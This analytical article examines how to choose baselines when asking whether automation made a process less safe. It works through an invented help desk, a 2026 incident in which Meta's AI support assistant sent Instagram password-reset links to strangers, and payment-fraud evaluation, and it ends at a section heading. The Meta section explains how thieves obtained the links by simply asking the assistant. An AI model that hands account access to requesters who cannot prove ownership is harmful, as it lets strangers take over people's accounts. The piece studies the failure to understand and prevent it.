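# Did automation make a process less safe? Choosing what to compare it with

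## What a safety comparison needs: a baseline, a measure and the same cases

Companies, hospitals and public agencies use automated systems for decisions that staff or simple scripts once made, such as who may recover a locked account, which payments to block, which benefit claims look fraudulent and which scans need a second look. Some of these systems follow fixed rules, but many of the newer ones use machine learning, including the large language models behind chatbots. All of them make mistakes, and when a mistake harms someone, critics often say that automation made the process less safe.

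The claim that a system made a process less safe is a comparison, so it needs more evidence than the system's failure. A failure means that the system produced a wrong result and somebody lost money, an account or their health. The comparison also depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same cases, in the same period, without the system. Nobody observed that outcome, so an investigator has to choose a process to stand for it, called the baseline. The system's failure rate alone doesn't show whether the process became less safe, because the staff may have failed more often than the system or hardly at all.

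Two processes can have the same number of bad outcomes but differ in how many people they harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so half of the remaining 40 percent survive anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Survival is 80 percent under both, but the second treatment kills some patients who would have lived without it, 10 percent of all patients, while the first kills none. Richens and colleagues define harm as a person's loss relative to a default action, such as a placebo or the usual standard of care, and they prove that the net gain from an action equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An automated system can therefore reduce the total number of victims and still harm people whom the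 old process would have protected.

### An invented help desk

In a fictional example, a company's staff handle 1,000 requests a week to restore access to locked accounts. Fraudsters trying to take over other people's accounts send 50 of these, and the staff let 10 of the frauds through. The company then switches to an automated system, which handles 10,000 requests a week, 500 of them fraudulent, and lets 50 of the frauds through. Meta faced a real dispute of this kind over an AI assistant and thefts of Instagram accounts.

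The failure rate per fraud attempt has halved, from 20 to 10 percent, but total thefts have risen fivefold. If both desks approve every genuine request, 8,550 more genuine users now get back into their accounts each week (9,500 against 950), or about 214 for each extra theft. People locked out of their accounts gain a great deal from the new desk, but account holders who never contact it gain nothing and run five times the risk of theft.

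A simple formula keeps the rate and the total apart:

total harm = cases × share that are attacks or hard cases × probability of failure × loss per failure

The term "hard cases" also covers fields without attackers, such as medicine, where an unusual scan is the equivalent of a fraudulent request. The first three factors give 10 thefts a week for the human desk (1,000 × 5% × 20%) and 50 for the automated desk (10,000 × 5% × 10%). If a theft costs its victim $400 on average, weekly harm rises from $4,000 to $20,000.

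Automation can change all four factors. The number of cases grows because each one costs less to handle and because people who had given up waiting now apply. The share of attacks can grow because fraudsters can probe an automated desk at any hour, as often as they like. The probability of failure may fall because checks are more consistent, but it can also jump because a trick that works once against software tends to work every time until somebody fixes the flaw. Loss per failure depends on which accounts the thieves choose and how soon anyone notices the theft.

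Now suppose fraudulent attempts rise to 2,000 a week, while genuine requests stay at 9,500 and the automated desk's failure rate doesn't change. Thieves take 200 accounts a week, at a cost of $80,000. The automated desk still fails half as often per fraud attempt as the staff did. But thefts are now about 1.7 percent of all requests, up from 0.5 percent when the automated desk opened and higher than the 1 percent at the human desk. The company and its critics could each publish a correct failure rate and disagree about whether safety had improved.

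*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same formula to criminals who use AI themselves. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack, with attackers who use little or no AI as the baseline. In seven of its nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage, and no single factor explained the rise. Nine security experts estimated one of the scenarios, and their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can never exceed one. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Still, the spread suggests that a help desk would also struggle to predict how many fraudsters will turn up, even though a tester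 can measure how often a given trick works.

### Five possible baselines

Comparing the automated process with the one it replaced, including the old process's actual faults, shows whether harm has changed since the switch. But the comparison depends on records that may not exist, since staff could not log a theft they never learned of. Medical researchers have long faced this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) accepts comparisons with patients from an earlier period only in unusual circumstances. General impressions of past results are often wrong, and untreated patients from the past tend to do worse than similar untreated patients in a randomised trial, which makes the new treatment look more effective than it is.

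Requests and attackers also change for reasons unrelated to automation, so a closer estimate of what would have happened without it is the old process under today's conditions. Clinical trials make a similar comparison with a concurrent control group, which is drawn from the same population as the treated group and studied over the same period. For the help desk, this baseline has two versions. If the company had hired enough staff to handle all 10,000 requests, and their failure rate had stayed at 20 percent, fraudsters would have taken 100 accounts. If it had hired nobody, the existing staff would have handled their usual 1,000 requests, with 10 thefts, and 9,000 requests would have gone unanswered. The right version depends on what the company would have paid for, and budgets set before the switch are better evidence of that than statements made after an incident.

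The best feasible alternative is the safest process that somebody could have built for similar money, whether or not anyone ran it. This baseline matters for deciding blame. If a one-day delay and a warning to the account's old e-mail address would have cut the automated desk's thefts from 50 a week to 10, then 40 a week were avoidable, no matter how many the staff would have allowed. Hindsight makes safeguards look cheaper and more obvious than they were. Whoever proposes the alternative should also count the genuine users whom a delay would have hurt.

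For people who would otherwise have received no help or no check, the right comparison is the no-service baseline. In account recovery, having no service would mean no thefts through the desk, but 9,500 genuine users would be locked out each week. In other settings, having no service can be the most dangerous option, as it can be for a patient who can't reach a doctor.

A fixed standard is a level of safety that the process must reach, however safe the earlier process was. A regulator might rule that no more than 1 percent of fraud attempts may succeed, and both desks would miss that by a wide margin. A fixed standard can show that the automated process is not safe enough, but not that automation made it less safe. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) combines a comparison with a fixed standard in its definition, under which an action harms a person only if the outcome is worse for them than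 an alternative outcome would have been and also falls below a default level of well-being.

| Baseline | Question | Thefts a week under the baseline | The automated desk's 50 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous process | Has harm changed since the switch? | 10 | Five times the total, at half the rate per attempt |
| Same process, today's requests, enough staff | What did automation change? | 100 | Half as many |
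| Best feasible alternative | Could a better design have prevented the harm? | 10 | 40 avoidable thefts |
| No service | Are people better off than with no help? | 0 | 50 more thefts, 9,500 users helped |
| Fixed standard of 1 percent | Is the process safe enough to run? | 5 at most | Ten times the limit |

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly rely on relative baselines. Many judge a new model by its marginal risk, the difference in risk from a chosen reference point, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how that reference point varies between developers. Most safety frameworks compare new models with AI that is already available rather than with people or with tools that use no AI, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Both works warn that risk can climb this way without anyone noticing. If each new version at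 the help desk is allowed to fail 10 percent more often than the last, a desk that starts at a 10 percent failure rate can be worse than the original staff by its eighth update, even though every update passed its test. An old process can also be a poor baseline from the start, because many existing human and automated systems never went through formal certification, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

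### Keeping the cases the same

Even with a sound baseline and a clear measure, the comparison fails if the two processes faced different cases. Selection effects are distortions that arise because the cases, or the errors that come to light, are not a random sample. Suppose the automated desk passes its most confusing requests to a few remaining employees. Their failure rate will rise even though they are as skilled as before, and the software will look better than it is. In a similar example from the FDA, a drug trial full of patients who had already failed to respond to the standard drug gives the new drug an advantage. Errors also come to light unevenly, since the theft of a dormant account may go unreported for years while the theft of a celebrity's makes the news.

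Selective labels are a selection effect in which a decision determines whether anyone can find out if it was correct. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to try machine learning. The company could learn whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer had approved the loan. Analysts could therefore check the software where it was stricter than the officers, but not where it was more lenient. The help desk has the same problem, because a person it turns away as a fraudster may have been the real owner. Statisticians have ways of estimating these hidden outcomes, notably in payment fraud and bail.

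A change of process can also change the number, targets or method of attacks, an effect called attacker adaptation. Whether automation increased or reduced thefts depends on whether this effect caused the rise to 2,000 attempts. If the extra 1,500 came because word spread that software now ran the desk, a fully staffed human desk would have faced only 500 attempts and let 100 through, so automation doubled the thefts. If a wave of fraud was hitting every company that year, the human desk would have faced all 2,000 attempts and let 400 through, so automation halved the thefts. The desk's own log, with its 200 thefts, is consistent with both explanations. Better evidence would be whether attempts jumped in the week of the launch, or whether fraud also rose at similar companies that had kept their staff.

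Statistical methods alone do not remove this difficulty. D'Amour explains that a leading method for handling selective labels assumes that a case's outcome depends only on the decision in that case, not on whether a person or a machine made it or on what happened in other cases. Fraudsters violate both parts of this assumption if they pick targets by who is answering and tell each other what works.

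A baseline is contaminated if automation has already changed how the comparison group performs. Employees who have spent a year approving a machine's suggestions may have lost the habit of checking for themselves, and employees in a supposedly unaided group may be consulting a chatbot on their phones. Using either group's failure rate to represent human performance before automation can make the new system look better or worse than it should.

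### Showing that a new process is not worse

A company may be content to show that its new process is cheaper or faster and about as safe as the old one, rather than safer. Researchers usually test this with a non-inferiority trial, which checks whether the new process is less safe than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. They calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data. If the interval includes no difference worse than the margin, they may call the new process non-inferior.

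In one week at the help desk, the staff failed on 10 of 50 fraud attempts and the software failed on 50 of 500. The software's failure rate was 10 percentage points lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 points lower to about 1 point higher, mainly because the staff saw so few frauds. That is enough to conclude that the software is non-inferior with a margin of 2 points, but not that it is better than the staff. Four weeks of data at the same rates would be enough to conclude that it is better.

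The FDA says a trial must be able to tell a good treatment from a bad one, or a finding of "no worse" means nothing. The same condition matters well beyond drugs. If testers send both desks fake requests so clumsy that any desk would reject them, the two will look equally safe, but the results will reveal little about how either handles real fraudsters. The margin also needs a justification. With a margin of 15 points, a desk that fails on a third of all attacks would pass.

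### How well researchers measure human performance

Claims that an AI model outperforms people depend on a measurement of human performance, and that measurement is often poor. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 113 human baselines, meaning studies that measured human performance for comparison with an AI model. It concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference reliably, even though developers often claim "super-human" results. A later conference version, published as *Position*, covers 115 baselines and reports that many studies tested too few people and that many gave the people and the AI systems different tasks. Such faults can make a model look too strong, as when it is compared with a few hurried volunteers, or too weak, as when it is compared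 with specialists who had no time limit.

*HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks, or standard tests, for models that work with both images and text. Of these, 52 have no human baseline. Of the 49 that have one, 47 give a score, but only one states how much time the people had, and only one gives their screen resolution. Without such details, a reader cannot tell whether the people and the models were tested under the same conditions.

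*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for details of any human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. A company that quotes the failure rate of its old help desk could report most of the same details from its personnel files, including the number of employees, their training, and the minutes per request.

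### Randomised studies of people with and without AI

Comparing a model's score with a human's shows little about how well people work with the model. Randomised studies measure this directly by assigning people or tasks at random to conditions with or without AI, then comparing the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded, and both groups work in the same period. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used such a trial to compare decisions made by a human alone, a human with AI and AI alone. A judge in Wisconsin saw a computed risk assessment in a random subset of bail hearings. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following them automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's.

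Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run studies of this type. The median study had 110 participants, which is small for questions of safety, because a failure that affects one person in a hundred would turn up about once. The researchers also defined "without AI" differently. Some gave the control group ordinary web search, while others offered human experts or different software. Anyone in a control group can cheat by opening a chatbot, whereas a patient in a drug trial can seldom get the test drug elsewhere. Participants usually know whether they have AI, so their expectations affect the results, and developers sometimes update a model during a study without telling anyone.

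The group without AI is also getting harder to recruit. In early 2025 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. It began a second trial that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In that trial AI appeared to shorten the work by 18 percent for programmers from the first trial and by 4 percent for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the new data unreliable because between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helps most, so the true speed-up is probably larger. A safety trial that needs a group working without AI would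 face the same refusals.

Randomising is easier before the old process disappears. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended phased launches, because companies seldom switch everyone over on the same day and the order of the switch can provide a comparison. The invented help desk could have kept sending a random tenth of its requests to staff for the first few months. If nobody did anything like this, an investigator has to rebuild the baseline from whatever evidence survives. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one procedure for estimating what the risk would be without large language models, which starts from historical rates, checks them against incident reports and past cases, and has at least one specialist review every scenario.

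## Account recovery at Meta: an AI assistant compared with staff, scripts and no help

In the spring of 2026, thieves took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support tool. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had built the tool for people locked out of their accounts. Commentators blamed Meta for giving this work to a machine. They assumed the earlier process was safer, but Meta's announcements include no failure rate for it, so the baseline has to come from leaked figures, complaints to state officials and reports of how the thefts worked.

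### From the launch to the breach notice

Meta admitted in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, published on 4 December 2025, that its support had not always met expectations. The company was testing an AI assistant, at first on Facebook, that could help people recover their accounts. It also reported that new account hacks on Facebook and Instagram had fallen by more than 30 percent in a year, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada had risen by more than 30 percent.

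Meta released the assistant widely on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) promised replies that typically took less than five seconds, and listed password resets among the tasks the assistant could do on Facebook and would later do on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

The thefts began four weeks later. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists the breach as occurring on 17 April and Meta as discovering it on 31 May. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw had existed for several months, which would date it to around the March launch or even earlier.

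On 31 May, instructions for the trick spread on Telegram. Meta switched the tool off the same day and cancelled the outstanding reset links. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, some users still reported losing their accounts after a spokesman said the problem was fixed. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images had appeared that weekend on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed that the Obama account had been hacked but disputed that the hacker used this method.

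Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the flaw. A locked-out user could ask the tool for a password-reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the e-mail address supplied did not match the one on the account. It did not check, so strangers received links to accounts they did not own.

The Maine entry lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. Whittaker (2026) wrote in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Meta had notified "at least" that many. Meta described its Nebraska count of 37 as an upper bound because some people who reset a password through the tool may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek applied the same caution to the total.

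Neither document states whether the total covers the whole world. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million people and 67 of the affected users. At that rate, the whole United States would have about 6,700, so the total of 20,225 probably includes users in other countries. This estimate is rough because thieves looking for valuable usernames don't choose their victims in proportion to population.

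### Conflicting reports on two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Meta wrote that thieves could log in only to accounts whose owners had not switched it on. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers also said that the trick had failed against every account with this protection.

Other outlets reported the opposite. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the hackers bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, and Quartz (2026) also described a bypass. Tangermann wrote that changing the e-mail address let the hackers complete the second step.

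Meta's version is more likely to be right, because the hackers agreed with it even though Meta had a reason to play down the flaw and they had a reason to boast about it. Reporters may have mistaken the one-time code that the assistant sent to the thief's address before a reset for the second factor. However, if any accounts with a second factor were taken over, they would be missing from Meta's count of 20,225, which included only accounts without one.

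Owners who had switched on two-factor authentication were safe from this method whether staff, a script or an AI assistant handled support, so the comparison matters only for owners who had not. Those owners bore the extra risk, and many of them had probably never contacted support.

### Did the AI fail, or the code around it?

In its letter, Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". Whether that answers the critics depends on what they mean by automation.

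This defence of the language model has some force. A model is useful for working out what a customer wants, but checking whether two e-mail addresses match needs no judgement, and ordinary code can do it reliably. If that code had refused the request, it would not have mattered how easily a stranger could persuade the model. A more suspicious model might still have stopped some of the thefts, but Meta has not said publicly how much the model was supposed to check.

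Meta took the faulty code path out of service by disabling the assistant, which links the code to the assistant. Blaming the code alone would treat this as an ordinary software error that could have occurred in a web form. It is unclear from the letter whether anyone could have reached the same path by another route, or before the launch. If so, some of the thefts could have happened without the assistant.

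Whether automation made account recovery less safe should be judged on the whole recovery process. Without automation, the assistant and the code and permissions that came with it would all be absent, and an owner loses the account whichever part failed. If a company could assess only the component that worked, it could clear almost any AI system of blame. Which part failed still matters for repairs, since a simple address check would have been a good fix here, whereas a cleverer model would have helped little.

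Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* contrasts the thefts with Meta's statement in March that it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems". That statement comes from a passage about content enforcement in Meta's announcement, so Meta may not have meant it to cover the support assistant. Still, a tester who asked for a link to someone else's account would have found the flaw.

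### Staff: the Oops channel

The best-documented way for people at Meta to restore an account was an internal channel called Oops, short for Online Operations. Employees filed requests through it for family, friends and public figures, and a support team restored access. Users with no contacts inside the company could not use it directly. Outsiders know about Oops largely from a November 2022 *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on internal documents and interviews.

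SecurityInfoWatch's *WSJ report* (2022) summarises findings that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors in a year over accusations of improperly taking over accounts. Meta said that in some cases workers had accepted thousands of dollars in bribes from hackers. Some of the accused were contract security guards at Meta's buildings whose logins let them request account resets. Two former guards denied wrongdoing and said they had each reset about 20 accounts for friends, family or people they trusted.

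The human process also had serious failures, but the number of people punished is not a failure rate. One corrupt worker can steal one account or hundreds, and workers who are never caught don't appear in the figures. A company that looks harder for abuse may also punish more people even if abuse is falling. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of fraudulent requests that reached Oops and the number that succeeded, and the reports include neither.

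They do give the volume of work. According to Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts*, the *Journal* found that Oops tasks rose from 22,000 in 2017 to 50,270 in 2020. That is enough to calculate a bound, meaning a limit that the unknown number of thefts could not have exceeded. From 17 April to 31 May is 44 days. At the 2020 pace, Oops would have handled this many tasks in that time:

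50,270 × 44 / 365 ≈ 6,060

Even if thieves had made every one of those requests and staff had granted them all, Oops would have given away fewer than a third as many accounts as the 20,225 in Meta's notice.

The calculation's weak point is that it relies on an old figure. The number of tasks grew by about 32 percent a year between 2017 and 2020, and the bound depends on how that number changed afterward.

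| Assumed Oops tasks a year | Tasks in 44 days | Share that would have to be thefts to reach 20,225 |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 (2017) | 2,650 | More than all of them |
| 50,270 (2020) | 6,060 | More than all of them |
| 168,000 (break-even) | 20,250 | All of them |
| 262,000 (2026, if earlier growth had continued) | 31,600 | 64 percent |

In the last row, Oops could have matched the assistant's total only if nearly two-thirds of its work had been handing accounts to thieves. The growth assumed in that row is also unlikely. Fox Business' *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking user accounts'* cites the *Journal*'s report that Meta had told employees to stop using Oops after its use increased. By 2026 the channel may have been much smaller than in 2020, or closed.

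A comparison with bribery also supports this conclusion. To take 20,225 accounts in 44 days, two dozen corrupt workers would each have needed to take more than 800, or about 19 a day. Takeovers at that rate would have been hard to hide in a channel that handled about 138 tasks a day in 2020.

The bound supports only the claim that more accounts were lost through the assistant than Oops could plausibly have lost in the same six weeks. It leaves out thefts through the ordinary password reset, which continued alongside both, and doesn't account for how much harm each theft did. Oops existed partly for public figures, so an average theft there could have done more harm than the theft of an average Instagram account.

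Above all, the bound compares totals. If Meta had hired enough staff to answer everyone who used the assistant, they would have faced far more fraud attempts than Oops did. Whether they would have lost more accounts depends on three numbers that aren't public: how many requests the assistant received, how many were fraudulent, and how often staff would have approved the fraudulent ones.

### Would a person have refused?

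The Next Web is confident about the last of these, arguing that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing the e-mail address. It says the old process was slow but at least required people to prove who they were. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the thefts, likewise attributes them to the extreme risk of leaving critical support work to a chatbot.

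Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that hackers can also trick human support staff into giving them access to someone's account. He said chatbots are just as ready to help and just as easy to persuade.

Neither side offers a measurement. The Oops cases do not settle the matter, because a bribed employee knows that the request is fraudulent and grants it anyway, whereas nobody can bribe a chatbot. But the cases also make it doubtful that staff always required proof of identity. According to Engadget, Oops included questions about where a request came from, and these did not prevent the abuse.

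An agent's response would have depended a great deal on what their screen showed. An agent who could see the address on file would probably have asked why the caller wanted to use a different one. But one who only typed in the new address, and trusted the system to reject a wrong one, could have sent the link as the assistant did. Meta could compare the two by sending the same fake requests, for test accounts, to trained staff and to a copy of the old assistant.

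Most trained agents would probably have refused a bare request to send a stranger the link, but some would likely have given in to a convincing story. That would make the staff safer per attempt against this trick, but not against bribery.

### Scripts: the ordinary password reset

Much of the earlier process was already automated. In an ordinary password reset, the user asks for a new password and the site sends a link or code to the e-mail address or phone number on the account, without involving staff or a language model.

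If a stranger had tried the 2026 trick on this script, it would have sent the link to the account's owner. The script was therefore safer than the assistant for that kind of request, provided it did not have the same bug. Meta has promised to review similar recovery procedures across its platforms, evidently to check for such problems.

Thieves had other ways around the script. The Next Web lists phishing, which uses a fake message or website to trick the victim into giving up a password; breaking into the victim's e-mail; and bribing phone-company employees to transfer the victim's number to the thief. A script can't detect any of these because it accepts whoever controls the inbox or phone as the owner. But each method takes skill, money or time for every account, which limits how many accounts one gang can steal.

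The script also failed owners whose accounts had already been stolen, and a count of thefts would not include those failures. A thief who gets in can replace the e-mail address and phone number, so that the reset link goes to the thief. One user told state officials that this had made recovery impossible. For people in that position, the alternative to the assistant was often more automation. According to the security blog Cybersecguru, quoted by Krebs on Security, recovering a valuable account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. By December 2025 Meta had added other ways to recover an account, including an optional selfie video and better recognition of devices the owner had used before.

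The best feasible alternative, which is rarely this easy to identify, is the same assistant with the script's address check. Meta has made that check a condition of switching the tool back on. The check would have stopped essentially all the thefts by this method without turning away anyone Meta had meant to help, since the company says the system should have rejected those requests anyway. But if Meta is right that some of the 20,225 were owners with a new e-mail address, the bug let them back in when a working check would have refused them.

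The thefts were therefore avoidable. That is the strongest reason to blame Meta, and it holds whether or not automation was a mistake in general.

### No help: complaints to the attorneys general

Many users would have compared the assistant with getting no answer. On 5 March 2024, 41 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and the District of Columbia, wrote to Meta about stolen accounts. Their letter, *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2024), quotes users who had filled in forms, sent identity documents and made phone calls without getting a reply. One had spent two years trying to recover an account that Meta had disabled. The attorneys general wrote that they refused "to operate as the customer service representatives of your company".

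Complaints about account takeovers on Meta's platforms had risen steeply. New York's office received 73 in 2019 and 783 in 2023, then 128 in January 2024 alone, about twice the 2023 monthly average. From 2022 to 2023, complaints rose by 256 percent in Illinois, 270 percent in Pennsylvania, 330 percent in North Carolina and 740 percent in Vermont.

These numbers are evidence of distress, but they aren't theft rates. A user whose account Meta restores the same afternoon has no reason to write to an attorney general, so complaint counts reflect both thefts and bad support. They also rise when more people learn that they can complain, perhaps from news about earlier complaints. They cover only a tiny part of the problem, since 783 people in a state of about 20 million can't be everyone who lost an account. Vermont's increase may look so dramatic because the state is small and started from very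 few cases.

The attorneys general noted that the rise came at about the time Meta announced some 11,000 layoffs, in November 2022, but acknowledged that they could not be certain the two were connected. The users' *Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Meta was less cautious, alleging that the company had "decimated" its support team and did nothing for people who lost their accounts to hackers. It also cited the letter for a rise in complaints "from 270% to 740%", which combines figures from two different states.

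A federal judge dismissed all the claims in January 2026 but allowed the users to file an amended complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026), the users had failed to identify promises in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken. The ruling therefore provides little evidence about how often Meta helped anyone.

If the alternative to the assistant was no help, thieves would have kept the accounts they had already taken by other means. The attorneys general described thieves who charged thousands of dollars to stored credit cards or posed as friends in need of money. Thieves have less time to do this when accounts are restored quickly, so fast recovery reduces the loss from each theft. The assistant may have prevented a good deal of harm this way before Meta switched it off.

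Meta has published the number of thefts but not the number of owners who got their accounts back, so it is impossible to say how much the assistant helped. The company claims a relative rise of 30 percent in successful recoveries, which could mean a rise from 20 to 26 percent of attempts or from 60 to 78 percent. That claim also covers 2025, when Meta was still testing the assistant.

The attorneys general asked Meta for the number of account takeovers over five years, along with information on its staffing and safeguards. In February 2026 the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a group of members of Congress, asked for Meta's response rate to complaints about fraud, scams and compromised accounts in each year since 2020. The takeover figures and response rates would supply much of the missing baseline.

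Even with them, as at the invented help desk, the people who gained would be different from the people who lost. 404 Media reported that victims of the thefts could not then reach a person about their problem, so the new process put some of them in the same position as the people it was meant to help.

### Had account hacks really fallen by 30 percent?

Meta claims that new account hacks fell by more than 30 percent in a year, but this is a before-and-after comparison, with no group of users who went without the new measures over the same period. Some of the fall may have come from criminals turning to other platforms or other kinds of fraud. The company also did not define a hack or say how many there were, and its figures would not include thefts it never detected.

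The claimed improvement can't be credited to the assistant either, because Meta published the claim in December 2025, more than three months before the wide release, and attributed the improvement to AI systems that look for suspicious logins. The same announcement covers better warnings, a redesigned security check-up and passkeys, which replace the password with a fingerprint, face scan or device PIN. Any of these could have contributed. In March, alongside its claims about content enforcement, Meta described an early test in which AI had stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a password change and edits to the profile. That is a single success, and the date Meta gives for discovering the Instagram flaw is still more than six weeks after the thefts began.

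The claim may still be true, and if it is, the thefts probably did not cancel the improvement. A 30 percent fall would equal 20,225 accounts only if about 67,000 had been hacked in the earlier year. Facebook and Instagram have billions of users, so the real number was almost certainly much higher. Automated detection could therefore have made Meta's accounts safer overall, while automated recovery made one part of the system more dangerous. Combining the two results would hide a serious and avoidable fault in account recovery.

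### One trick, thousands of accounts

The assistant's flaw changed the number of attacks as well as their chance of success. If a thief tries to take 100 accounts through the invented help desk, where staff let through 20 percent of frauds, the thief gets 20 accounts, and each of the 80 refusals gives an employee a chance to notice that something is wrong and warn the others. If the accounts are unprotected, the same thief gets nearly all 100 from software with a missing check, and no refusals alert anyone. Other thieves can then use the same method once they read the instructions.

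The Next Web similarly says that stealing a short username, which collectors buy and sell, once took technical skill or a bribe but now takes only a short conversation with the assistant. Krebs on Security reported hackers' claims that the names they had seized were together worth more than half a million dollars. Rewards that large, for almost no effort per attempt, gave people who would never have tried phishing a reason to steal usernames.

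Thieves would have stolen some of these accounts anyway, since those who lose one method often move to another. The assistant therefore caused fewer thefts than the total, but probably not many fewer. The older methods needed separate work for each victim, and few thieves would have done that work for thousands of ordinary accounts.

The thefts average about 460 a day over the 44 days, but Meta's notice does not give daily figures. A steady rate from April would mean that a small number of people had quietly used the flaw for weeks. A surge on the last weekend would mean that the total was due more to publicity on Telegram than to how long the flaw stayed open.

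A company can remove a shared flaw everywhere at once, which it can't do with human error. Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the thefts, whereas retraining a large support staff would have taken weeks. Meta's delay in noticing the thefts did more harm than the time it took to stop them. If the thefts ran at an even pace and Meta had noticed them after one week, thieves would have taken about 3,200 accounts. That is fewer than the 6,060 requests Oops could have handled in the full 44 days, so the limit on Oops's capacity would not have been enough to show that the assistant lost more accounts than staff would have.

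## Payment fraud and bail: when a refusal hides what would have happened

Meta could count the Instagram accounts that its assistant handed to strangers because each theft left a trace, but a refusal leaves much less evidence. If a payment company blocks a purchase, no cardholder complains, and nobody learns whether the buyer was a thief or the card's owner. Similarly, if a judge holds a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether release would have been safe.

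Payment fraud and bail both involve selective labels. A label is the fact used to judge whether a decision was right or wrong, such as a fraud report or a new arrest.

| Decision | The case would have ended badly | The case would have ended well |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Visible mistake | Visible success |
| Refuse | Hidden success | Hidden mistake |

A stricter process looks safer than it is because the hidden mistakes are all refusals. Software that blocked half of all payments at random would cut recorded fraud by about half. Few of the genuine customers it turned away would appear in the figures, since most people whose card fails try another one, whereas someone falsely accused of benefit fraud has a reason to appeal. So a company that replaces its reviewers with stricter software can report less fraud even if the software is no good at recognising it.

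### Testing a new model on approved payments

Stripe, which handles payments for online businesses, gives each payment a risk score and by default blocks those that score too high. It warns businesses that write their own rules that they have "no way of knowing" which blocked charges would have been fraudulent. When a payment goes through, the business learns of fraud through a chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes the charge and the bank takes the money back from the business. That can take weeks or months, and it never happens if the cardholder doesn't notice.

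Testing a new fraud model only on approved payments, because their outcomes are known, favors it over the old model. Suppose a company's old model approves 99,000 payments and blocks 1,000. The approved payments include 200 frauds, and the new model would have caught 100 of them. The old model caught none of the 200, because any fraud it caught was blocked, so the new model can't catch fewer frauds than the old one on this test.

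But suppose 600 of the 1,000 blocked payments were also frauds, and the new model would have let half of those through. Then the old model catches 600 of 800 frauds, or 75 percent, and the new one only 400, or 50 percent. The company would switch to a much worse model because of a test in which it appeared to be much better.

The same test is biased the other way for wrongly blocked customers. It includes only payments the old model approved, so it counts every genuine customer the new model would block but none of those the old model blocked. Treating every blocked payment as fraud doesn't help either, because the new model would then be scored as wrong whenever it correctly approved a payment the old one had blocked.

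The problem gets worse when a company uses these payments to train its next model. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud detection, describes a team that trains one model at the end of a year and another a year later, using the same method and the same amount of data. The second model is clearly worse. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model having blocked the frauds that the second needed to learn from, rather than to a change in fraudsters' behaviour. PyData's summary of another 2018 Stripe talk warns that models trained this way would "forget" how to detect the frauds that earlier models had stopped.

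### Releasing a few flagged payments at random

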